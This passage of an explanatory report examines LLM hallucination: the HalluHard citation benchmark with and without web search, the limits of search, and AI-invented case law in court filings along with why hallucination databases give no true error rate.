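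The rule can also slightly penalize a model as knowledgeable as Fable for learning more. If Fable learned the answer to one more question per 100 on which it now abstains, its contribution would fall from 10.04 to 10.00, because the same 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it missed. Developers who trained models to improve this number would have a reason to reduce errors but almost no reason to add the last few facts.

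### Long answers with citations

Many users can let a chatbot search the web, which makes short factual questions a weak test. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that GPT-5 with search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the limit for a benchmark with an estimated 3% error rate. They built a harder test from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

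For the first three subjects, a judging program takes five claims from each answer, searches for each cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim has a reference failure if the source doesn't exist or the model described it wrongly, and a content failure if the source exists but doesn't support the claim. In programming, a whole answer fails if it relies on a package or function that doesn't exist. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the program agreed with two human reviewers on 97% of reference judgments and 88% of content judgments.

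The table gives failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 used its thinking mode.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
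| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. It helped most in research and medicine. Failure rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, but these increases could be due to chance.

On research questions, search prevented a larger share of invented references than of unsupported claims. With search, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a paper's title appears on many web pages, while its detailed findings appear only in the full text. This fits the evidence that models recall best what people have written down most often.

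Search did not remove the content failures, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could find that a paper existed and still have to guess what it said. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedias, which probably accounts for much of the gap between them.

These rates don't measure fabrication, because a claim may be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, and a model that declines to make a claim gives the judge nothing to check. The models also date from late 2025, so newer ones may do much better. But the test catches errors that a quick check would miss. In one example, a response correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

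In the three subjects that required citations, models made more errors as conversations grew longer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The model reads its earlier answers as part of the prompt, where an invented case looks like any other citation. In programming, failures became less common as the conversation continued, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

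Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions to see when they would abstain. Some questions were about real but obscure artworks and papers, and others were about ones the researchers had made up. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real but obscure ones. This agrees with the studies of model internals, in which a partly familiar name was enough to prevent a refusal. Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less.

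### How search fills a gap and where it fails

When a model searches, it writes a query instead of an answer. A search engine returns pages or extracts, and the application adds their text to the prompt. The model then answers using the fact in the prompt. This works whether the fact is newer than the training cutoff, was left out of the training data for copyright reasons, did not fit in the parameters, or is stored but hard to recall.

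A model that can search may not do so if it overestimates what it knows. This is the most likely reason ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. Jackson and colleagues argue that poorly calibrated models use tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when needed. Not guessing is therefore more valuable when a model can search, because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look up the fact instead of abstaining. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that small, cautious models may be particularly well suited to work that involves search.

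Writing a good search query also takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expands the abbreviation as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for something that doesn't exist, and the user may never see the invented name in the query.

Search may also return pages that are out of date or apply somewhere else. It can return the same outdated page that the model learned from in training. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyzes the responses to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and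 several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The models may not have invented these answers, since each may have been true at another time or place.

Finally, the model may misread or go beyond the documents it retrieves. Legal research services retrieve real documents before the model answers, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such services still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes newer tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

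Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a service that automatically catches some of these errors by comparing citations with more than 18 million in its records. It can flag cases that do not exist, but a person still has to read the real ones to find out whether they support the argument.

### Invented cases in court filings

Without that check, invented cases can end up in court filings. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The case became the best-known example of fabrication by a chatbot. More recently, a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The *Guardian*, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search.

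Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

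The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, but some cases enter the database late, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise. The database grew by about 1,620 cases in under 11 months, while the quarterly figures for 2026 total only 1,390, so roughly 230 of the additions seem to date from earlier years.

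Even if models invented as many cases as before, part of the fall could also be because lawyers became more careful, or because judges stopped thinking invented citations were worth mentioning in their decisions.

### Why the court cases give no error rate

A model's error rate on citations is the number it invents divided by the total number it writes. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, contains neither figure. He describes it as mainly covering decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits invented cases that lawyers deleted before filing or that nobody noticed, as well as the correct citations that chatbots supplied.

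The count also depends on how easily Charlotin can find decisions. According to Vaquill AI, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database on October 10 came from the United States, where court records are unusually accessible, so this does not mean that American lawyers make more of these errors. Lee (2026) gives a similar warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* about a British collection of suspected and confirmed cases. 64% of its entries involve people without lawyers, but this does not show that they are more likely to make such an error, because nobody knows how many of them used AI.

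Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by 955 documented hallucination cases to get a rate of one in 41,000. The 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, and hallucinations that nobody caught are missing from the 955.

The result depends heavily on these two assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that people used AI in one in five cases and that courts caught one in ten of the cases with invented citations. Then 9,550 of the 8 million cases involving AI would be affected, or about one in 840, which is roughly 50 times Clio's figure. This would still be a rate per case, not per citation, and it would combine old and new models, and chatbots that did and did not search.

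To estimate how common invented citations are, researchers have to check documents whether or not anyone has complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Such an audit can measure how many false references reach readers, but not how often models produce them, because authors may have removed others before submitting.

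Courts could similarly check every filing automatically, a possibility that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* That would give a reliable rate of nonexistent cases cited per filing. To measure how often a particular model invents cases, researchers would still have to give it a fixed set of legal questions, with and without search, and check every citation it produced.
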